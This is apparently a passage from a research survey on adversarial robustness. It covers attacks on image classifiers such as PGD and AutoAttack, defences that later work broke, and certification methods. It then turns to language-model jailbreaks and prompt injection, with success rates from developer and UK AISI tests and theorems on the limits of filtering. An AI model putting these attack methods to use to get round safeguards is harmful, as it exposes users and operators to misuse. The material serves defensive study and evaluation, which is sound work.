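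A verifier needs less trust if it writes out a proof that a simpler program can check. In one case of the two-neuron example, a successful attack would need 2x₁ > 2.5, while the attack limit requires x₁ ≤ 1. Doubling the second inequality gives 2x₁ ≤ 2, which contradicts the first. The proof for this case is the multiplier 2, and a checker only has to do the arithmetic. By Farkas' lemma, such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues used this idea in an independent checker for proofs from the verifier Marabou. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring proofs is a longer-term goal for the competition.

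AI already writes verification software. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck, which finished second in the 2026 competition, in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers. An AI-written verifier differs from an AI-written formal proof, though, because Vibecheck finds its answers by computing bounds and splitting cases, and those answers are only as reliable as its code.

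A formal proof about a network also has to describe the network in the language of a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step. This is true whether a person or an AI writes the proof. Daggitt (2026) warns that just writing down a network with tens of millions of parameters may crash such a program. It may be more practical to prove the certificate checker correct once, then run it on the large numbers outside the proof assistant.

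### Uncovered changes and inputs

A certificate covers only the changes in its perturbation set. A certificate for l-infinity changes of 8/255 does not cover a sticker on a traffic sign, or a photograph moved sideways by one pixel. Verifiers can handle some realistic changes, but often only tiny ones. In one benchmark in the competition, a camera turns or moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre. Certificates for text need a different measure of change, such as the number of edits.

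A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. If a network labels a picture of a peacock as a toaster, a certificate for that picture guarantees that every similar picture will get the same wrong label. Certified accuracy excludes these cases because the test images come with correct labels, but a user with a new photograph has no such label to check against.

That user may also receive an image that an attacker has already changed. If the network's answer on the received image has a certified radius of at least ε, and the attacker changed the image by at most ε, the original image would have got the same answer. The user can reject every image with a smaller radius, but the attacker can then try to get images rejected by reducing their radius. With a Lipschitz network, an image is certain to be accepted after the attack only if its radius was at least 2ε before it. The CIFAR-10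 network in the table classifies 81.7% of images correctly with a radius of at least 36/255, but only 68.6% with a radius of at least 72/255.

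## Experiments on image classifiers

For CIFAR-10 and l-infinity changes of up to 8/255, the highest certified accuracy is 35.5% and the highest accuracy under attack is 75.3%. Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and nobody knows where between these two figures the robust accuracy of the most robust existing network lies. Most large image classifiers are too big for a verifier, so nearly all the evidence about their robustness comes from attacks.

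### How an attack works

Most attacks use the same method that trains the network, gradient descent, but adjust the input instead of the weights. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random allowed change δ and repeats the step

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x + δ) ),

where clipping cuts every coordinate of δ back to the range from −ε to ε. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, at most eight steps find the best possible attack on a linear classifier, because the signs of its gradient never change. The loss of a deep network has many local maxima, and PGD can get stuck at one where the label is still correct. The measured accuracy is then too high.

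AutoAttack, the usual benchmark, runs four different attacks and counts an image as correct only if all four fail, so accuracy can be much lower than under a single attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports CIFAR-10 networks with an accuracy of 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. It also reports results for networks trained on a one-step attack. With changes of up to 4/255, these networks had an accuracy of 61.58% under AutoAttack. With changes of up to 8/255, they classified 84.89% of unaltered images correctly but none under AutoAttack.

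### Why the attack must suit the defence

A defence can also stop a standard attack by removing the gradient that the attack uses. Rounding every pixel to one of a few levels does this, but an attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if that step were missing, and the resulting change to the image often fools the network with rounding too.

*Dithering Defense* (2026) tests a related idea, dithering, which replaces smooth shades with patterns of a few fixed levels. In an image search task, this raised the largest network's precision from almost zero to 88.85% under an attack that ignored the defence. We can conclude little from this about how well the defence would work against an attacker who takes the dithering into account.

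In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a defence from a paper at a leading security conference, which reported 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Carlini ran the paper's own attack on some of the images, accuracy rose to 100%. If following the gradient in one direction helps the model, following it in the other should hurt it, so Carlini reversed the direction by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

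*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. Some papers broke eight, nine, ten or thirteen of them at once, because breaking just one no longer counted as a research contribution. Carlini and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could break defences. The best agent on real research code broke 21% of 51 defences, and another agent broke 75% of 24 simplified versions written as exercises. AI agents have become much more capable since then, so testing a new defence is probably easier now.

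### Where adversarial training stands

Adversarial training is the main defence that has survived. Without it, nearly all networks fall below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025). The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defended networks by their AutoAttack accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the leaders as of July 2026 (CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes):

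| Dataset | Norm | Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2 | 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | l-infinity | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four results come from the same 2024 method, and the leaderboard has no newer entries.

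Robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered images. The ten most robust ImageNet networks average 13 percentage points lower in accuracy than the best ordinary network, and on CIFAR-10 the difference is about 6 points. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable for the data they constructed. For photographs, much of the loss in accuracy seems to have come from the training methods. In Bunzel's figures, robust ImageNet networks published in 2019 averaged 25 points below the best ordinary network of the time, and those from 2024 averaged 14 points below.

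Adversarial training can also overfit. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tracked the 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images that were hardest to learn. When the step size dropped at the 100th pass through the data, the network began to classify attacked versions of these images correctly, and its accuracy on attacked test images began to fall. Leaving these images out of training made the network more robust.

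Peng and Yang's theorem about memorised noise probably does not explain this, because CIFAR-10 images are too far apart. Memorising the hard images must have affected the network's predictions on inputs far from them.

### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether larger networks and more data would solve the problem. They adversarially trained eight sizes of network, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million artificially generated images. They then fitted the loss with the formula

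L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of images and E the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. B and E also depend on how realistic the images are. The fit helped them choose a more efficient combination of size and data, and their best network reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, when the previous record was 71.07%.

The same fit predicts that accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic images. Approaching that ceiling would take about 10³⁰ operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the paper's best network needed. Two versions of the formula gave similar values of E, but both extrapolate over almost nine orders of magnitude, so the exact ceiling is uncertain. The leaderboard record has since risen by only 1.6 points, which is consistent with the predicted slow progress.

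Three members of the research team also classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the network got wrong, and were right about 64% of them on average. If people would also get the other 7,371 right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. The match may be a coincidence. The attack targeted the network, and an attack designed to fool people might fool them more often. Three team members are also a very small sample, and they made mistakes on the unaltered versions of these images too.

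Bartoldson and colleagues judged that the attacks had changed 727 of the images enough that they no longer clearly depicted their original class. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Without the 727 images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49%.

For about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images, a change of 8/255 can alter the label that a person would give. This complicates the argument that human vision proves robust classifiers are possible. The distances between classes that Yang and colleagues measured suggest that a classifier could keep every original label within that radius, but it would then have to disagree with people on these images. A ceiling below 100% therefore does not show that robust classification is impossible, because the benchmark may count some reasonable answers as errors.

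### Does size help without adversarial training?

The law of robustness does not imply that a large network is smooth, and experiments also show that size alone does not make a network robust. *Dithering Defense* attacked three undefended networks from one family, the largest with 300 million parameters, using changes of up to 3/255. Precision fell below 1.6% for all three under every attack. This matches the theorems of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues about two-layer networks.

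Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, seem to find the opposite. Across 36 image models, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a 13.4-point drop in the attacks' success rate, and a tenfold increase in training data with a 3.2-point drop. But the attacks included geometric masks, noise and unusual artistic styles, and none used the network's gradient, so this is weak evidence about tiny changes chosen to fool the network. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that, without safety training, larger language models are not necessarily more robust.

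Size does help with adversarial training. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, the most efficient number of parameters grew at nearly the same rate as the number of images. Under the law of robustness, the required size is also proportional to the amount of data, but this match is weak support for the law because language models trained in the ordinary way show the same pattern. Most of the networks in the study also saw each image only once, so they had little chance to memorise noise, which the law assumes they do.

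### The region a network assigns to a class

In March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, proposed a geometric explanation for adversarial examples. For each class c, they consider the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to it:

{ x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 },

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for c. For CIFAR-10, D is 3,072. They sampled each class region like this:

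1. Start from pure noise, with every colour value drawn at random between 0 and 1.
2. Change the image in the direction that increases the log of p(c | x) fastest, and clip values that leave the range from 0 to 1.
3. Repeat until the probability exceeds 0.9, then keep the image.

They collected up to a million images per class and measured how many directions the images vary in. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal directions, the participation ratio is

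(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Images that vary equally in k directions, and not at all in the others, have a ratio of k. If one direction has variance 9 and nine others have variance 1 each, the ratio is only 3.6, because the first direction accounts for half of the total variance.

For an ordinary network with a robust accuracy of 0%, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072. Natural photographs of a single class had a ratio of about 10. Another estimate, based on the distances between neighbouring images, gave about 20 dimensions. On ImageNet, the ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for the class regions of an ordinary network and about 20 for natural images. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, gave similar results, even when a meaningless string of letters replaced the class name.

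Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks assign exponentially more images to a class than people would. If the images assigned to a class nearly fill the space of all images, every photograph must be close to one of them, so a small change can move any photograph into the wrong class. On this view, building a robust network requires first shrinking the set of images assigned to each class.

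The experiments tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different robust accuracies. More robust networks had lower participation ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust. The average squared distance from a noise image to the region rose with robustness, from nearly 0 to about 600. In the most robust networks, a few of the sampled images looked like horses, dogs or deer. These came from the classes with the lowest participation ratios, which were between 80 and 140 in one network. Nearly all the other samples looked like noise.

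### Does the dimension cause the fragility?

The correlation is clear, but none of these experiments changed the dimension of a region directly. The robust networks had all received some form of adversarial training, which could lower the participation ratio and raise robustness without one causing the other.

It is also doubtful that the participation ratio measures the dimension of the region. Strictly speaking, every such region has all 3,072 dimensions, because an image with a probability above 0.9 stays above it after any small enough change. And a million images of untouched noise would have a ratio of about

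3,072 / (1 + 3,072/1,000,000) ≈ 3,063.

A tiny change to a noise image is enough to make a fragile network confident about it. The sampled images are therefore still almost pure noise, and their ratio has to be around 3,060 whatever the shape of the region. The ratio and the distance measurements both show that the region is close to nearly every noise image, so the two successful predictions are not independent.

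A classifier can have a high ratio and still be robust. Suppose it labels pictures "bright" or "dark" by whether their average brightness is above 0.5, and all real pictures average about 0.25 or 0.75. No change of 8/255 can flip any of these labels. To make a noise image "bright", the sampling procedure raises all its pixels by about the same amount. The resulting images still vary in nearly every direction, so the ratio is close to the maximum. Low-dimensional regions could still be necessary for recognising horses and dogs, but that would need a separate argument.

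The fixed threshold of 0.9 is also a problem because robust networks typically give a probability of only 60 to 70% to CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly, while ordinary ones often give at least 95%. Multiplying a robust network's scores by a constant above 1 would make it more confident without changing any label, so its robust accuracy would stay the same but its class regions would generally grow. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect this difference in confidence.

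Salvatore and colleagues support their explanation with a toy model, where the class region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is a kind of average radius. As d rises to 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, and a change of 8/255 to every coordinate has an l2 length of only 1.7. Even a full-dimensional ellipsoid can thus be out of the attacker's reach, because its distance also depends on its size.

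*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper, found a correlation in the other direction. It estimated the dimension by searching random flat slices of image space for images that the network classified confidently. If the search needs slices of at least d dimensions to succeed, the region has an effective dimension of about 3,072 − d. Networks with higher-dimensional regions withstood noise and other image corruptions better, and wider networks had higher-dimensional regions. Fort and Ganguli worked on both papers.

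The two findings are compatible, because the papers measure dimension differently and the earlier one did not test attacks. But they show that the sign of the correlation depends on the measure of dimension, the kind of robustness and the choice of networks. A better test would train networks to give low-confidence predictions on noise, without using attacks, and check whether their robust accuracy improves. A network could plausibly learn to do this while staying just as vulnerable to attacks on photographs.

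### Robust networks still disagree with people

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robust networks agree with people about ambiguous images, as would be expected if robustness and human-like perception went together. The study used four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, with accuracies under AutoAttack from 42.2% to 62.3% at 4/255. An image generator produced 1,008 pictures on which two of the networks confidently chose different classes, for example lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the same two classes.

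Each of the four networks predicted people's choices on the pictures designed around it with an accuracy between 48.6% and 51.3%, while the majority vote of other people predicted them with about 86% accuracy. The networks' average had to be 50%, because the two networks each picture was designed around disagree on it, so exactly one of them matches each person's choice. The networks' accuracies therefore show only that none of the four was noticeably closer to people than the others.

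A fairer comparison used 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Partial robustness around photographs therefore doesn't make a network's classes match ours elsewhere. No network is fully robust, so we don't know whether full robustness would make them match.

### Useful features that people ignore

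Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks are fragile because they rely on patterns that really do predict the label but that people do not use. Lee and colleagues give the definition. For labels y of +1 or −1, a feature g is useful if

E[ y · g(x) ] ≥ ρ

for some ρ > 0, and it is also robust if this still holds when an attacker changes x to make y · g(x) as small as possible. In the example from Tsipras and colleagues, the weak features are useful but not robust, and the strong feature x₁ is both.

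In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues slightly changed each training image so that a network assigned it to a different class, and then relabelled the image with that class. Almost all the new labels looked wrong to a person, but a new network trained on these images classified ordinary test images well.

The example from Tsipras and colleagues shows how this can happen. Suppose the new labels are random. The attack shifts the weak features to match the new label but leaves x₁ almost unchanged, so x₁ does not predict the new label. The new network learns to use the weak features, which are enough for high accuracy on unaltered data.

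This is strong evidence that some adversarial changes contain genuine information about the wrong class. It does not show that all of them do, or that a network classifying photographs must trade accuracy for robustness. Salvatore and colleagues object that the theory cannot explain why robust networks have such compressed class regions. But a network that does not respond to weak patterns in noise becomes confident only after larger changes to its input, and its sampled images will then vary in fewer directions.

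### Features that share directions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions cannot all be perpendicular, so each feature responds a little to others. Normally only a few features are active, so the interference is small, but an attacker can activate many at once so that their effects on one target add up.

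For example, suppose 100 features share 20 dimensions, as unit vectors spread evenly in all directions. The squared inner products of one of these vectors with all 100 add up to 100/20 = 5. An attacker who changes the 100 input features in proportion to these inner products can move the target by √5 (about 2.2) times the length of the change. If every feature had its own dimension, the factor would be 1.

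Gorton and Lewis trained 30 toy networks of this size and controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often each feature was active. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs with opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. These results are evidence that superposition and vulnerability affect each other in these toy networks.

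For a real network, Gorton and Lewis could test only one direction, whether more robust networks have less superposition. They compared versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, that had been adversarially trained against attacks of different strengths. For each version, they trained sparse autoencoders to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The more robust versions were easier to reconstruct, which they take as a sign of less superposition.

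The theory of Ilyas and colleagues also predicts this result. If adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, the network has fewer features left to represent, so they need to share directions less. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the amount of superposition in a real network while keeping its features the same, and nobody has a method for this yet.

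### What remains untested

The experiments most clearly support the theorems that ordinary training leaves networks fragile at any size. They also agree with Schmidt and colleagues' result that robustness can take more data, since Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million images, 10,000 times as many as CIFAR-10 provides. But no experiment has measured the minimum amount of data needed for robustness.

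The geometric theorems are harder to test, because nobody knows the true density of photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues removed the images that the attack had made unrecognisable, but their network still failed on about 20% of the rest, and people could recognise most of those. Geometry is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for these failures, although we do not know how well people would recognise images altered to fool them.

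It is also an open question whether robust learning is computationally intractable for photographs. Experiments could refute intractability by producing a robust network, but no number of failed attempts could prove it.

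## Language models

A language model reads a prompt and writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. Developers train most of these models to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt that gets around this training is called a jailbreak. In a prompt injection, an attacker instead hides an instruction in text that the model reads while performing a task for someone else. Both resemble adversarial examples, but the definitions used for images fail for text.

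### What counts as a small change to a text?

Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't change "cat" slightly the way they can brighten a pixel by 1/255. Networks convert each token into a list of numbers, but a point halfway between the lists for "cat" and "dog" generally corresponds to no token. If a certified radius around these numbers is smaller than the distance to the nearest other token, it covers only the original prompt.

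The number of tokens changed in a sentence does not measure how much its meaning has changed. Changing "take 10 mg daily" to "take 100 mg daily" alters a single number and makes the advice dangerous. "The usual amount is ten milligrams every day" shares almost no words with the original but means the same. A perturbation set that allows enough token changes to include that paraphrase would also include most other sentences of similar length.

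Models can be sensitive to wording even when nobody is attacking them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested 25 innocent rewrites of each of 309 harmful queries and found that the probability of a harmful reply depends on the phrasing.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that someone trying to misuse a model has no reason to hide changes to a prompt from human eyes. A jailbreak can therefore be an entirely new prompt, with no original input from which to measure a distance.

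Finally, the correct reply to a request often depends on policy, unlike the correct label for a photograph of a peacock. One company may allow its model to explain a software flaw to anyone, and another only to verified security staff. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a June 2026 case in which a hacker announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one.

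Requiring the reply to stay the same would avoid this problem, but it is far too strict. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) notes that a reply would then count as a failure if it opened with a different word. One also cannot certify each token separately by assuming that the earlier ones are fixed, because changing one token changes the probabilities of all later ones.

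Replies are also random, so a single refusal shows only that one reply was safe, as *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) stresses. If F is the set of forbidden replies, a natural replacement for robust risk is the worst-case failure probability:

max over all prompts x of P( reply is in F | x ).

### Certificates for a limited number of edits

If the attacker is limited to a few edits, some of the methods for images still work. *RS-Del* (2023) adapts randomised smoothing to text classifiers by deleting random tokens instead of adding noise, so the votes come from shortened copies of the text.

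If each token is deleted with probability q and an attacker inserts, removes or replaces r tokens, the random deletions remove every trace of the edits with probability qʳ. The attack therefore lowers a label's share of the votes by at most 1 − qʳ. With q = 0.9 and a vote share of 99%, the label keeps its majority after any six edits, but each vote is based on only a tenth of the text on average.

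Kumar and colleagues certify a filter that detects harmful prompts. Their procedure, erase-and-check, defends against attackers who add up to d tokens to the end of a prompt. It removes between 0 and d tokens from the end and runs the filter on every resulting version. One of these versions is the original harmful prompt, so the attack fails if the filter detects that prompt.

The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a received prompt of 100 tokens and d = 20, the number of versions to check is:

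| Added tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | About 2,000 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

The certified accuracy on harmful prompts is at least the filter's ordinary accuracy on them, which was 92% with the language model Llama 2 and 100% with a smaller classifier trained for the task. A filter that flagged everything would also score 100%, so the accuracy on safe prompts matters too. With d = 20 and tokens added at the end, the Llama 2 version let through 97% of safe prompts and the classifier version 98%. The certificate does not cover attacks that reword the request.

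*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) certifies robustness to synonym substitutions and reports better bounds with less computation than earlier methods. Its guarantee comes closer to covering changes that preserve meaning, but still excludes most paraphrases.

### Can training remove a behaviour?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, making an undesired behaviour rare does not make a model safe. They write the model's distribution over texts as a mixture,

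P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊,

where P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well and α is tiny. A prompt changes the weights of the two parts by Bayes' rule. Let β be a lower limit on the average evidence that each sentence from P₋ gives in favour of P₋ over P₊. Some prompt of about

( ln(1/α) + ln(1/e) + ln 4 ) / β

sentences then makes the whole model behave badly. More exactly, if behaviour is scored from −1 to 1 and P₋ never averages above some negative score γ, the model's average falls below γ + e.

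Experiments with Llama models suggested values of 18 to 30 for ln(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. With ln(1/α) = 20, β = 10 and e = 0.01, the bound is 2.6, so three sentences are enough, although α is only two in a billion. Making α a million times smaller adds just 1.4 sentences to the bound. The estimates of α and β are rough because nobody can extract the true P₋ from a model, so Wolf and colleagues substituted models fine-tuned to misbehave.

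The theorem requires P₋ to keep behaving badly after every prompt while its initial weight α stays fixed. A positive probability of bad behaviour is not enough. For example, suppose a model ignores its prompt and makes each sentence harmful with an independent probability of one in a billion. No prompt can raise that probability, and the theorem does not apply because long runs of harmful sentences become vanishingly unlikely. The theorem's relevance to real models therefore depends on whether they contain something like a persistent P₋.

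In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of replies, so harmful replies that were possible before remain possible. In their experiments, more filtering reduced the rate of harmful replies until it levelled off above zero. They identified harm by keywords, so some of the remaining cases may be measurement errors. A harmful reply can also remain possible but be too unlikely to matter.

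### A bound that holds for every prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, showed how to keep the probability of a given reply low whatever the prompt. They combine a capable model L with a small guide model G, trained only on a permitted subject such as medical questions. L proposes a reply y of N tokens to the prompt x, and the system accepts it only if

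L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y),

where k sets how strict the test is. After T rejected proposals, the system declines to answer. On each attempt, the chance of returning y is at most the right-hand side, so overall it is at most

T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

This bound does not depend on the prompt because the guide does not take the prompt as input. If a forbidden reply has ten tokens and the guide gives each a probability of 0.01, then with k = 2 and T = 5 the system returns that reply with a probability of at most about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, whatever the prompt.

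However, this bound covers only one exact reply, and many replies are forbidden. For all forbidden ten-token replies together, the bound is about five million times the total probability that the guide gives them. If that total is one in a billion, the bound is 0.5%. For 100-token replies, the factor grows to about 10⁶¹, so the bound is useless unless the guide's total is below about 10⁻⁶¹.

Emde and colleagues consider it intractable to sum the probabilities of all forbidden replies, so they limit the probability of each reply in a test set. They suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹ for an operator who handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden reply a year. This is reasonable if only one reply is forbidden, but a million different forbidden replies, each at that limit, could together appear more than 300,000 times a year. The method also suits only narrow subjects, since a general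 assistant has no small permitted domain on which to train a guide.

### Limits on filtering

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) studies defences that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. It proves that if the possible prompts form a connected space, no continuous rewriting rule can leave every safe prompt unchanged and also make every unsafe prompt safe. The proof is computer-checked.

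For example, let prompts be numbers between 0 and 1, with those below 0.5 safe. The rule must leave safe prompts such as 0.49 and 0.499 unchanged, so by continuity it also leaves 0.5 unchanged, which is not safe. But one such rule, "replace x by 0.5 if x is larger", lowers every other unsafe prompt to 0.5, so the failure is slight. A stronger theorem shows that some prompts stay strictly above the threshold, but only if the danger rises steeply enough compared with how fast the rule can reduce it.

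Real prompts are separate sequences of tokens, so they do not form a connected space. A rule could leave every safe prompt unchanged and replace every unsafe one with the same harmless request, though the hard part is recognising which prompts are unsafe. For finite sets, Bhatt and colleagues proved only that a complete defence must sometimes turn different prompts into the same one, which does no harm here.

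Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that filtering out harmful prompts can be infeasible. They assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to create but take a long, predictable amount of computation to solve. Under this assumption, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model with harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from the harmless ones, because only the model has time to solve the puzzle in a harmful prompt.

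Ball and colleagues also proved that when harm is hard to judge, filters on a model's replies can fail even if they use more computation than the model. They conclude that external filters cannot make a model safe. Their theorems, which rely on specially constructed models, support only the weaker conclusion that no filter of this kind works for every model. The theorem about time-lock puzzles in prompts also does not cover filters as powerful as the model.

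*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no guardrails can robustly enforce a policy on prompts. But a model with a limited input length accepts only finitely many prompts, so a long enough list could in principle give the correct decision for each one, and the practical obstacle is computation.

### Why most cases are not enough

Other guarantees limit a system's average failure rate. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) prove such a guarantee for judges, models that classify another model's replies as safe or unsafe. The bound depends on the judge's error on labelled examples and the number of bits needed to describe what fine-tuning changed. In one setting, they reduced this description from 576 bits to 80 by using a single scale for all 32 layers of the judge.

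Suppose a judge is wrong on 10% of 10,000 examples. With 95% confidence, the formula limits its true error rate to about 21% if the description has 576 bits, and to about 14% if it has 80. Both limits assume that future prompts and replies come from the same distribution as the examples.

An attacker can violate that assumption by choosing the prompts. A judge that errs on one prompt in a million has a very low average error, but an attacker who finds such a prompt can submit it every time. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) strengthens certificates against random changes of wording, but these certificates likewise don't rule out errors on wording that an attacker chooses.

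Rare errors can be the most harmful. UK AISI mentions proposals in which AI systems debate each other and a theorem guarantees honesty in all but a fraction ε of cases. If ε = 0.1%, up to 1,000 of a million decisions could go wrong, and the guarantee does not prevent these from being the decisions with the worst consequences. The Institute therefore asks whether one can restrict what a system can do in those cases.

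In Anthropic's February 2026 tests of prompt injection, as reported by VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded. Some cases were evidently much harder than others, so the success rate for one attempt does not determine the rate for a persistent attacker.

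### How well current models resist

Developers' reports from 2026 mostly describe progress. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than its predecessor, and said in September that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. However, Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

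Independent testers at UK AISI found universal jailbreaks, which work for many kinds of forbidden request, in every system they had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). Finding one for requests about biological misuse took 10 minutes with one system and more than seven hours with another released six months later. More capable models were not reliably more robust, and the strength of the safeguards depended mostly on how much effort the developer had put into them.

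The number of hours experts spend searching for a failure measures how findable it is, which matters more for security than whether one exists. But this number depends on the particular experts and the methods they know, so it doesn't give a lower limit on the effort a future attacker will need.

### Questions from the UK AI Security Institute

In its learning-theory agenda, UK AISI lists several questions about worst-case robustness on which it knew of no earlier work. One is whether a PAC-Bayes or compression argument can bound the probability of a jailbreak that remains after training, and whether having a model check its own output provably improves the bound. Lamb and colleagues come closest to an answer, but their bound is on a judge's average error over a fixed distribution. Emde and colleagues' earlier bound covers every prompt, but only for one reply at a time.

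Another question in the agenda is how many malicious instructions an attacker must inject to force a given error rate. Wolf and colleagues' theorem has a similar form, but it gives a prompt length sufficient for an attack to succeed, whereas a defender needs a length below which every attack fails. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that no defence can have a failure rate of zero if a model represents instructions and data in the same way, which leaves open whether the rate can be made negligible.

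Another question is how much extra data, or how large a parameter change, is needed to provably rule out an adversarial string found after deployment, without retraining from scratch. Blocking the exact string is easy, but a variant with one different token would get through. A useful answer must therefore specify the variants it covers, which again requires a perturbation set for text. Erase-and-check provides one for added tokens, provided the filter recognises the original string, but it does not change the model itself. There seems to be no published theorem on how much data or how large a parameter change would make the model itself robust to such variants.

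Finally, the Institute asks for bounds that connect an attacker's influence to the severity of the harm, which can range from a typo in a hospital discharge note to a recommended hundredfold overdose. Nobody seems to have answered this directly. If failures have probability at most p and cause harm of at most H, the expected harm is at most pH, but an attacker who can choose the failure will choose the worst one. Lowering H means restricting what the system can do, for instance by having separate software reject any dose above a fixed maximum. This limit holds for every prompt, but someone has to specify the dangerous outcomes in advance.
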